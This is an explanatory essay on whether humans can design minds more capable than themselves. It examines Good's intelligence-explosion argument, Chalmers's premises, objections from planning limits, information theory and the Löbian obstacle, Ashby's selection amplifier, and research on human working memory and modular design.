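# Can people design machines more intelligent than themselves? Human planning limits and the intelligence explosion

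## Good's argument and the step that people must take first

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine capability, caused by machines designing better machines. The reasoning is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better still, which could design another, and machines would soon be far more capable than people. The British statistician I. J. Good put the idea into print around 1960, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued over it since. Much of the argument concerns what happens once the series is under way, but people must build the first machine in it. It is natural to doubt that they can, because a mind is extremely complicated, complicated things need planning, and a human brain can plan only so much.

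### What Good argued and what he assumed

An early version, from Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, opens at the moment when a machine "good enough" to design a better one already exists. The version that people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

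1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is hard to deny. The move from 3 to 4 is less secure than it looks, since being a better designer than people does not obviously mean being good enough to outdo oneself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing link. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasoned, a machine that people designed is at most as good as the best machine people can design. A better designer than people can go past that mark, and therefore past itself. (For the later generations he needed a further assumption, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate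 gains in the ability to design.)

These steps don't explain how the first ultraintelligent machine comes to exist. The argument is conditional, so it could be sound even if nobody ever builds such a machine. Later statements of the argument often share this starting point. For example, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that begins with human-level AI.

Good had views about the first step, but he presented them as guesses. He offered "no blueprint", and he thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He favoured a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, while its builders found the right settings by trial and successive approximation. Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had sketched the route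 in stages. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million involved the human form, so Good suggested that perhaps the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at a baby's level would cost many times more, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design.

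Good was equally optimistic about the last stretch in his 1965 article. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost", but he gave no calculation for that figure. His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. These errors are some evidence that the first step is harder than he supposed, but they are little evidence about whether people can eventually take it and none about what would follow.

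Many writers now use the term *recursive self-improvement* for the loop in step 4, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for both cases. The loop can also involve more than one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement that includes AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment, and is recursive because each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. Some authors define "explosion" much more strictly than Good did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and its models show that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks can prevent an explosion.

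### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers broke the path into stages, which makes it easier to see where people come in. In his vocabulary, AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI, before long.
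2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++. Chalmers's timings are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Good's reasoning supports only the third premise. The first two describe steps that Good took for granted, and people do most of the work in those steps.

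For the second premise, Chalmers relied on what he called an *extendible method*, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human-level AI leads further only if such a method produced it, or if the AI helps people find one. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation that reproduces a particular brain's function from a scan of its structure, has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought, however, that emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters could speed up the search for an extendible method. He expected direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible, because people can keep improving programs, learning algorithms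 and evolutionary algorithms.

So it matters how people reach human-level AI as well as whether they do. If they succeeded once and nobody could improve on the result, the first premise would be true but the second would have no support.

Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. If people lack the capacity to build a mind at or above their own level, one of his premises is false, because inability is not a defeater.

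He considered the possible objection that "there are limits on our capacity to create intelligence" and that they lie exactly at the human level. He found this not very plausible, and a limit in exactly that place would be a strange coincidence. However, the doubt about planning does not depend on such a coincidence. If people can plan only systems far simpler than a brain, the limit lies well below the human level, and the first premise fails.

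Chalmers also noted that the loop need not start at the human level. A system much less intelligent than a person overall, but able to design a somewhat better one, could in principle start a series of designs that ends above human intelligence, though he was not sure that such systems are possible. *The New Atlantis*, a magazine that covered one of his talks, reported that he added that direct human methods would not work and that simulated evolution was the most plausible way. Someone who holds that view can accept that people will never design a superior mind themselves and still expect one to appear.

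### The planning objection

The doubt about the first step has four parts:

1. A mind better than a human mind is a very complex system.
2. To build a complex system, people must plan it.
3. A person can hold in mind and reason about only a certain amount of interacting detail. Call this the *planning limit*.
4. So people cannot build a mind better than their own, or can do so only very slowly.

The last line contains two very different claims. The stronger is that people can't build a better mind, however long they work at it. In that case Good's argument may be valid but never apply, unless there is some other way around the limit. The weaker claim is that people do eventually build one, but the planning limit makes every stage slow. That would have been enough to make Good's forecast for the twentieth century wrong, but it wouldn't refute Chalmers, whose first premise allows centuries.

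As it stands, the objection does not establish the strong reading. Human planning is limited, but showing that the limit is too low for the task would take estimates of both the limit and what the task requires, and the objection's four parts contain neither. The finished machine may be enormously complex, but what matters is the complexity of what its builders must specify, which may be much less. In Good's proposed machine, for example, the builders would choose the parameters of the network and connect it to its senses and limbs, and the network would "largely take care of" meaning by learning. If anything like that works, the second part of the objection needs qualification. The third part describes one person planning in their head, while engineers work in groups, on paper and with computers.

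Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea of runaway machine intelligence, raised this worry too. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that popularised the idea, also describes how it might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware has much further to go, and progress in chips might level off because there is no way to "automate the complexity of the design work". His example concerns computer hardware rather than minds, but the obstacle is recognisably the planning limit, and he had the same remedy in view, which is to have machines do more of the designing.

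### Raising human intelligence first

The planning limit applies to people's current brains. If people could first make themselves more intelligent, the limit would move, and they might then build what their predecessors could not. Good described this second route in his 1962 chapter. He wrote that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for an explosive development in the arts and sciences would lie with "specially bred men and women", and that the ceiling might hold only until those people worked on the problem. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

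Vinge described the second route more fully. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first is the usual AI project. He called most of the others Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely the easier route, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Building on a working mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one. He thought amplification could begin modestly, and reckoned in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

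The planning objection still applies here, though with less force because nobody has to specify a whole mind. Vinge estimated that a connection into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but making one would require understanding the fine-scale architecture of vision and placing a huge number of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding a channel of that capacity alongside the brain's existing ones would be far harder. More ambitious enhancements may therefore require designers to understand more of the brain, and the first designers would themselves be unenhanced.

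Chalmers also counted brain enhancement as a possible path to AI+, but he suspected that enhancement which keeps the biological core would be at best a first stage. A biological core probably limits speed, and the brain's architecture may limit thought. A first stage might still be enough to answer the planning objection, if it makes people intelligent enough to build the machine.

### Faster, more numerous, better at thinking

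"More intelligent than a person" can mean at least three things, and they bear on the planning limit differently.

A machine could think as a person does, only faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Even so, speed alone could increase explosively. Chalmers took an argument for this from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are human-level machines running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, so within four years speed would pass any finite value. Physical limits would stop this long before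 then. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate quantities, and an explosion in one does not require an explosion in the other.

Machines could also be more numerous. Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, which Chalmers labelled a "population explosion". Good observed in 1962 that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow. Machines in close enough communication could act as one, he added, and whether to count them as one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

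A machine could also be better at thinking, meaning that it understands things no person would understand given any amount of time. This is roughly Vinge's "strong superhumanity", and it is the only kind of superiority that clearly raises the planning limit. A faster designer reaches the same limit sooner, and a thousand designers get past it only where the work divides into pieces that one designer can understand. Speed and numbers are therefore good answers to the weak reading of the objection, which is about time, but uncertain answers to the strong reading.

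Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, which is more than the loop needs. Chalmers showed that the argument works with any capacity if increasing it proportionately increases the ability to create systems with that capacity. Programming ability might be one. On this view, people need only build a machine that is better than they are at the relevant kind of design, even if it is worse at much else.

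As of October 2026, AI systems beat experts at some intellectual tasks and not at others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites an AI-designed algorithm that multiplies matrices more efficiently, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reports that AI systems are still limited on long, complex tasks. Whether people can build a better designer than themselves is therefore now partly an empirical question.

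## Whether a designer can in principle make something more capable than itself

On the strong reading of the planning objection, no designer could make anything more capable than itself, however long it worked. If that were true, it would settle whether people can design machines more intelligent than themselves before we looked at any evidence. People have defended this claim with arguments about causes, instructions, information and self-knowledge, some of them older than computers. "Capable" has to mean capable of thinking or designing here, since a crane can obviously lift more than the engineer who designed it.

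### Causes and effects

René Descartes, in the third of his *Meditations* (1641), held that a complete cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He used this principle to argue that God exists, since he was not infinitely perfect himself and his idea of an infinitely perfect being must therefore have come from such a being. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he applied similar reasoning to machines. If someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we can fairly ask how they got it. They may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics thoroughly, or been clever enough to invent it.

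A similar thought underlies the design argument for God, which holds that living things show too much design to have come from anything but a designer. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of papers by the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, traces that argument to the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in.

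Descartes's critics objected that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, though none of the three is alive (many people then believed that flies came from lifeless matter). Descartes answered that either flies have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, or sun, rain and earth are not their complete cause. This reply saves the principle, but the principle can then no longer show that engineers are unable to build machines more capable than themselves. An engineer is only part of a machine's complete cause. The rest includes the materials, the laws of physics, the work of earlier engineers and, if the machine learns, everything it learns from. The principle allows all of these together to contain more than a single mind does. It also treats capability as a substance that a cause must have before passing it on. That is hard to reconcile with evolution, which produced human minds without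 planning anything.

The mathematician John von Neumann studied a version closer to engineering in lectures he gave in the late 1940s. Machine tools are usually more complicated than the parts they make, so it seems that a machine which builds machines can only build simpler ones. Organisms are an obvious exception, because they reproduce without loss and some of their distant descendants are more complicated. Von Neumann worked out how an automaton could do the same:

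1. A constructor builds any machine from a written description of it.
2. A copier duplicates the description.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.
4. If the description covers the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine is a replica that can reproduce in turn.
5. If the description also covers some further device, the new machine is the original plus that device, and so more complex than its parent.

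The automaton uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite series of descriptions inside descriptions. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones. He thought this growth in complexity could become "explosive".

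Von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity, so the threshold is informal. Building also differs from designing. The constructor makes whatever the description specifies, but somebody or something has to write the description of the extra device. Von Neumann noted that random changes to that description could pass to later generations, as mutations do. This would produce new descriptions without an author, but with no assurance that they are any good. His result therefore refutes the claim that a builder must be more complex than what it builds, but it does not affect the planning limit.

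### Machines that do what people tell them

A second argument starts from how computers work. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of all machines, and nobody knows how to order a machine to think better than people, then no machine will think better than people.

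Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this happened mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us wrongly assumes that a mind which knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he said philosophers and mathematicians are prone to. A person can give a machine all its instructions and still not know what follows from them.

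Turing admitted that surprise alone would not satisfy a critic, who could credit the surprise to the person's creativity rather than the machine's. Later in the paper he compared minds to nuclear piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size starts a disturbance that dies away, while in a larger pile the disturbance grows. Most human minds seemed to him subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few produce whole theories. He asked whether people could make a machine supercritical and proposed to try by teaching one as they would a child, though he offered no proof that this would work.

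In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and pointed to an existing checkers program that could beat the person who wrote it. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. In a learning program, the programmer still chooses the factors, but the program periodically reviews its past games and resets the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning. Wiener called this a second level of machine, one whose policy improves with experience. He saw no definite limit to how many levels people could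 add, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote that checkers program, disagreed in print within months. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

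Samuel wrote this even though his own program could beat him, but he and Wiener were mostly arguing about different things, Wiener about whether machines can surpass us in skill and Samuel about whether they have a will. Applied to skill, the slogan has two meanings. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the record of play, the slogan is true of every machine but doesn't limit how skilled a machine can be, since a great deal can follow from them. If it covers only what the programmer knew or chose, the checkers program is a counterexample, because Samuel did not choose the weights it used to beat him.

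His later comments fit this reading. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier Wiener paper in remarks sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, still called Wiener's fears "almost paranoid" and thought that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings. Yet he did not object to machines outperforming people, and he expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them.

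### Information

A more exact version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of its shortest description. Write *K*(*s*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *s*. Suppose a program *p* runs on an input *x*, stops, and outputs *y*. Then

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p*, *x* or *y*. The proof is short. Take the shortest description of *p*, the shortest description of *x*, and a fixed instruction to run the one on the other. Together they print *y*, so the shortest description of *y* cannot be longer than that.

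Let *p* be a designer, *x* everything the designer has read and observed, and *y* the design of a new machine. This treats the designer as a program, which some philosophers would dispute. The shortest description of *y* can be no longer than *p* and *x* combined, plus the constant. If greater ability required a longer shortest description, this would limit how capable a machine the designer could make.

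It does not. Here is a complete player, in Python, for any finite two-player game in which both sides see everything, one side's win is the other's loss, and turns alternate:

```
def value(position):     # for the player to move: 1 win, 0 draw, -1 loss
    if position.finished():
        return position.result()
    return max(-value(p) for p in position.after_each_move())

def best_move(position):
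    return min(position.after_each_move(), key=value)
```

The program tries every possible sequence of moves and replies to the end of the game, then picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. With a page or so of rules added, it plays perfectly. A programmer who is hopeless at noughts and crosses could write it and never beat it. Given the rules of chess and enough time, it would play better than any person ever has. By contrast, the shortest description of a billion random bits is enormous, but the bits have no ability at anything. Description length is therefore a poor measure of capability, and a limit on description length puts no useful limit on capability.

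The solver finishes noughts and crosses almost at once but would never finish chess on any real computer. The inequality doesn't reflect this difference, because *K* doesn't depend on how long a program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses a puzzle that results from leaving out computing time. Deterministic processing cannot meaningfully increase information as measured by either Claude Shannon's theory or *K*, yet AlphaZero, a game program from DeepMind, learned sophisticated strategies without studying human games. It had only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. The paper proposes measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. It separates the structure that such an observer can extract from the part that still looks random, and calls the amount of structure *epiplexity*. Such an observer can find much more structure in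 the data than the process that generated it contains. This is close to Turing's point about consequences, but it adds a way to measure the structure. It also describes human designers better than *K* does, since they have limited computing power too.

Computation does not always help in this way. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to language models that generate their own training data. A model of a given size and running time has little left to learn from data that is too simple, and data that is too hard looks like noise to it. It can learn only from data between these extremes, so a self-improving system has to keep producing material of the right difficulty.

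The other term in the inequality is *x*. Designers don't have to supply all the information in a machine, because data can supply it, and the machine can keep collecting data after they have finished. The information argument still has some force here, because computation can work out the consequences of the rules of chess but can't reveal the population of a town. A machine that knows more facts about the world than its designers must get those facts from the world, and may need to run experiments.

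### Minds that model themselves

The fourth argument is that a mind would need a complete model of any mind at or above its own level to design it, and that no mind can hold a complete model even of itself.

The claim about self-models is partly right. A finite memory cannot store an item-by-item record of everything in it and have room left for anything else. A machine also cannot always predict its own behaviour. If it is built to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, any prediction it reaches will be wrong. But a machine can contain a complete description of itself. Some programs print their own code, and von Neumann's automaton carries its own description.

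The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that designing something requires modelling it completely. Whoever wrote the solver above does not know which opening move it would choose in chess, and could not find out by thinking. But they do know that no other move would guarantee a better result. Engineers usually rely on this sort of knowledge, about what a system will achieve rather than each thing it will do. Wiener allowed that people may in principle understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but pointed out that this could take longer than the machine takes to act. That is a serious worry about control, and it presupposes that people can build the machine before they understand it.

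A narrower difficulty is that a consistent formal system strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a system, *T*, can prove "if *T* proves *A*, then *A*" only for statements *A* that it already proves.

This matters for a machine that insists on proof. Suppose it acts only after proving in *T* that the act is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule:

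1. To approve the successor without checking each act, the machine must prove in *T*, for every possible act, that if *T* proves the act safe then it is safe.
2. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves that every act is safe.
3. A system that proves every act safe is useless as a check.

The machine could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, one whose soundness *T* can prove. But that successor would have to use an even weaker system for its own successor, so the systems would get weaker with each generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle" to machines that rewrite themselves.

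The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for a machine to trust its successor, but doesn't stop the machine from building one. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy, so it doesn't depend on the successor being more capable. The machine can also avoid it by checking the successor's proofs one at a time, or by settling for a high probability of safety, as engineers do with bridges. The obstacle is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers every later generation, but it doesn't bear on whether people can build a superior mind.

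### Ashby's selection in two stages

The replies so far show that four arguments for impossibility fail. Ashby tried to show how a designer of ordinary ability could succeed. In a 1952 paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer, and answered that it can if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. The real designer is then the person together with the environment. Descartes's reply to his critics invites the same point about complete causes.

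Ashby set out the method in a 1956 essay, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He began by treating all problem-solving as *selection*, which means picking a good option from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. A doodling child, or anything else that moves at random, could write the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 by accident. Ashby reckoned that the equation takes 73 binary symbols to encode, and that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence over a hundred thousand times a second. But neither the child nor the air has any tendency to reject the wrong equations.

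He next considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared it to a rule medieval engineers might have stated, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker with a shovel now keeps a whole factory running. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker lifts coal into the furnace, and then the coal burns. Energy is conserved in each stage, but the second involves far more of it.

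Selection can work the same way if the designer selects something that will do the selecting, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve to pick out the stones. Ashby measured selection in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely options. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. That choice leads to a much larger one when his secretary finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

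The example shows that the two amounts can differ, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence than it appears to be, because Ashby could have looked up the number himself. The extra 14.6 bits come from the directory, which somebody had already compiled, and from the name "Green", which picks out one entry in it. The directory has the same role as the coal, and the example doesn't show what would replace it when nobody has the answer.

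His other illustration is stronger. Someone asks for an economic organisation that will stay stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Those conditions take only a few lines to write down, but perhaps no one can find arrangements that meet them. The designer supplies an *evaluator*, a test that scores a candidate without showing why it works, and the machine finds the arrangements that the designer cannot.

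Ashby proposed making the selection automatic by coupling the system that needs fixing to a second system that comes to rest only when the conditions hold. Until then, the second system keeps disturbing the first. The pair can settle only when both are at rest, so any state it settles in meets the conditions. He had built a small device on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another and four needles that had to stay steady at the centre. When they did not, the machine changed its internal settings and tried again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

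The homeostat is not intelligent, but it finds settings that its maker did not foresee, which is enough for the argument. The argument also requires a test that people can build. People can easily test for some abilities they lack, as when a poor chess player sees who won a game. For other abilities, such as good judgement about a whole society, a simple test may leave out most of what matters.

### Bigelow's objection

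Ashby presented his chess-player in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings where researchers from several fields developed the ideas of cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener and von Neumann, objected that the random element in such a machine adds no information. If he was right, it is hard to see how the random element could give the machine anything that the designer left out.

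He was right about the random source, provided that "information" means information about the answer. A stream of random bits contains a lot of information in Shannon's sense, because nobody can predict it, and its shortest description is about as long as the stream. But nobody can learn from it which chess move is good, because the mutual information between the stream and the right answer is zero. If good options are scattered without any pattern, a machine that tries the possibilities in order will do as well on average as one that picks them at random.

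The objection overlooks what the machine learns by testing candidates. Each pass or fail gives it information about where the answer lies, which its designer may never have had. In his 1956 essay, Ashby answers a related objection, that all the variation comes from the machine and so from the designer, by connecting the machine to a noisy vacuum tube. The noise supplies candidates the designer did not plan, but more noise would not make the machine better at choosing among them. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby held that people and computers can select better than chance only as a result of information they have received and processed, a position Bigelow could have accepted.

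The remaining difficulty is time. Ashby proved that if his coupled systems settle down, they settle on a solution, but not that they do so within any useful time. How long they take depends largely on how much information each test gives. In the directory of 50,000 numbers, questions that split the remaining entries in half would find Green in at most 16 steps. If the only possible test is to dial a number and ask for Green, the average is about 25,000 calls, because the first wrong number gives only about 0.00003 of a bit. With tests that poor, each further bit of selection doubles the average number of tests. Finding one particular 73-bit string, the size of Ashby's doodled equation, could take a machine that tries a billion a second about 300,000 years. Designers who want to go beyond what they can plan therefore need tests that rule out many candidates at once, or problems they can break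 into parts and solve separately.

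## How people design systems too complex for one mind to hold

An airliner has millions of parts, and people design and build it even though nobody can hold all of it in mind. The planning limit therefore restricts how much a designer can think about at one time, not how complex the finished product can be. How far designers can get past this limit depends mostly on whether the design can be divided into pieces and how much effort it takes to coordinate the people working on them.

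### What one person can plan

Estimates of the limit start with short-term memory. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed later experiments and lowered the figure to between three and five. Cowan counts *chunks*, which are groups of items strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else in mind. Someone trying to remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS has twelve items to hold, or only four if they recognize FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

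Cowan therefore relied on experiments that stopped people from forming bigger chunks. Some experimenters showed large arrays too briefly for anyone to group the items, and others made people repeat one word so that they could not rehearse the items. The estimates clustered around four chunks. Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the limit, and Cowan listed seven rival views, including that memories fade with time and that no separate short-term store exists. His later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives the same range of three to five chunks for young adults.

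A limit of four chunks still lets people hold a lot of information, because a chunk can be large. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could then place about 16 pieces from memory and a beginner about four, but most of the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. The master had learned thousands of groupings of pieces and could remember a position as a few of them.

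Design also requires reasoning about how things affect one another. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave 30 academics graphs of statistical interactions and asked them to complete sentences describing what the graphs showed. If fertiliser helps wheat more in wet soil than in dry, for example, there is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and water. If water changes the effect of fertiliser more in clay than in sand, the interaction is three-way, and nobody can work it out by considering only two variables at a time. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way problems, and on five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. In an article from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford warned that workers facing too many variables may resort to a simplified version of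 the task and make wrong decisions as a result.

To measure how far ahead people plan, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a two-player game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They wrote a program that scores positions by their visible features, explores promising continuations, drops weak ones and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They adjusted the program's settings to match each player's choices, then measured the length of the sequence of best moves it considered. With the best-matching settings, the sequence was four to six moves long, counting both players' moves.

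Practice helped only a little. Thirty people who played over five sessions gained about 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, planning depth rose by roughly one move over 100 games. The increase in depth is more certain than the absolute depths, because players reported looking less far ahead than these estimates suggest, the later moves in the program's plans are only loosely worked out, and a version that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates.

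In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) related the result to an old dispute over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be connected, since better players in the study were also better at reconstructing the features that matter in the game, which could let them evaluate more positions in the same time.

People do much worse when their actions take effect after a delay. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied the beer distribution game, an exercise from MIT in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships beer to the next link in the chain and orders more, which takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs $1. The players may not discuss their plans. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight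 a week from week 5 onwards.

Sterman started with 48 games and kept the 11, with 44 players, whose records were accurate enough. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand had risen by four cases a week, but factory orders climbed from four to an average peak of 32. Sterman found that he could predict most of the players' orders with a rule of this form:

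orders = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × beer already on order)

Here *α* is the share of any shortfall that a player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best setting for both was 1. The players' average *β* was 0.34, so they largely forgot about beer they had ordered but not received. One factory manager with a *β* of zero ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of the new beer arrived, and later had 69 cases in stock. After the game, most players blamed the customers, and many drew a graph of demand rising and falling in a wave.

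The ban on talking makes the game harder than running a real business, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the ordering rule had no more information than the players. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that the swings persisted even when players knew the range and likelihood of customer demand in advance. The game is tiny by engineering standards, so unaided planning can fail even in a system with only a few parts, if there are delays between them. In this case, a player could solve the problem by writing the ordering rule down once and then following it.

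These experiments measured what individuals do in minutes or hours, mostly in their heads, on problems that the experimenters had made hard to divide. They did not measure the complexity of what people can build. Halford's team deliberately chose problems that do not break into smaller ones, whereas engineers try to divide their problems into parts.

### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the best-known explanation of why dividing a system into parts helps. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches with 1,000 parts and have to put down their work whenever a customer telephones. Each time Tempus does so, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. An interruption therefore loses him only the unfinished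 subassembly he is working on.

Suppose that the chance of an interruption is *p* each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let *E*(*k*) be the average number of additions needed to complete an assembly of *k* parts, including those wasted. The watchmaker must first get *k* − 1 parts in place and then add one more, and with probability *p* has to start again from nothing. So

*E*(*k*) = *E*(*k* − 1) + 1 + *p* × *E*(*k*)

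which, starting from *E*(0) = 0, gives

*E*(*k*) = ((1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1) / *p*

With Simon's figure of one interruption per hundred additions, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million, and the average watch takes him about 2.3 million additions.
2. Hora makes 100 small subassemblies, 10 larger ones and the final watch, which is 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.
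3. Each of these takes about 10.6 additions on average, so a watch takes Hora about 1,174.
4. Tempus therefore needs about 2,000 times as long.

Simon's own rough estimate was 4,000. He assumed that each of Hora's attempts used five parts. That is about right for an interrupted attempt, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on *p*. If the telephone rings once per thousand additions, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Subassemblies help enormously when a job is long compared with the time between interruptions, and much less otherwise.

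The watchmakers already know how to make a watch, but a designer has to work out how to make something. Simon extended the idea to problem-solving by treating recognisable progress as a stable subassembly. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 10²⁰ combinations, and a burglar would have to try half of them on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries. The clicks let the burglar check each part of the answer separately, as a designer can by testing a wing or a subroutine alone.

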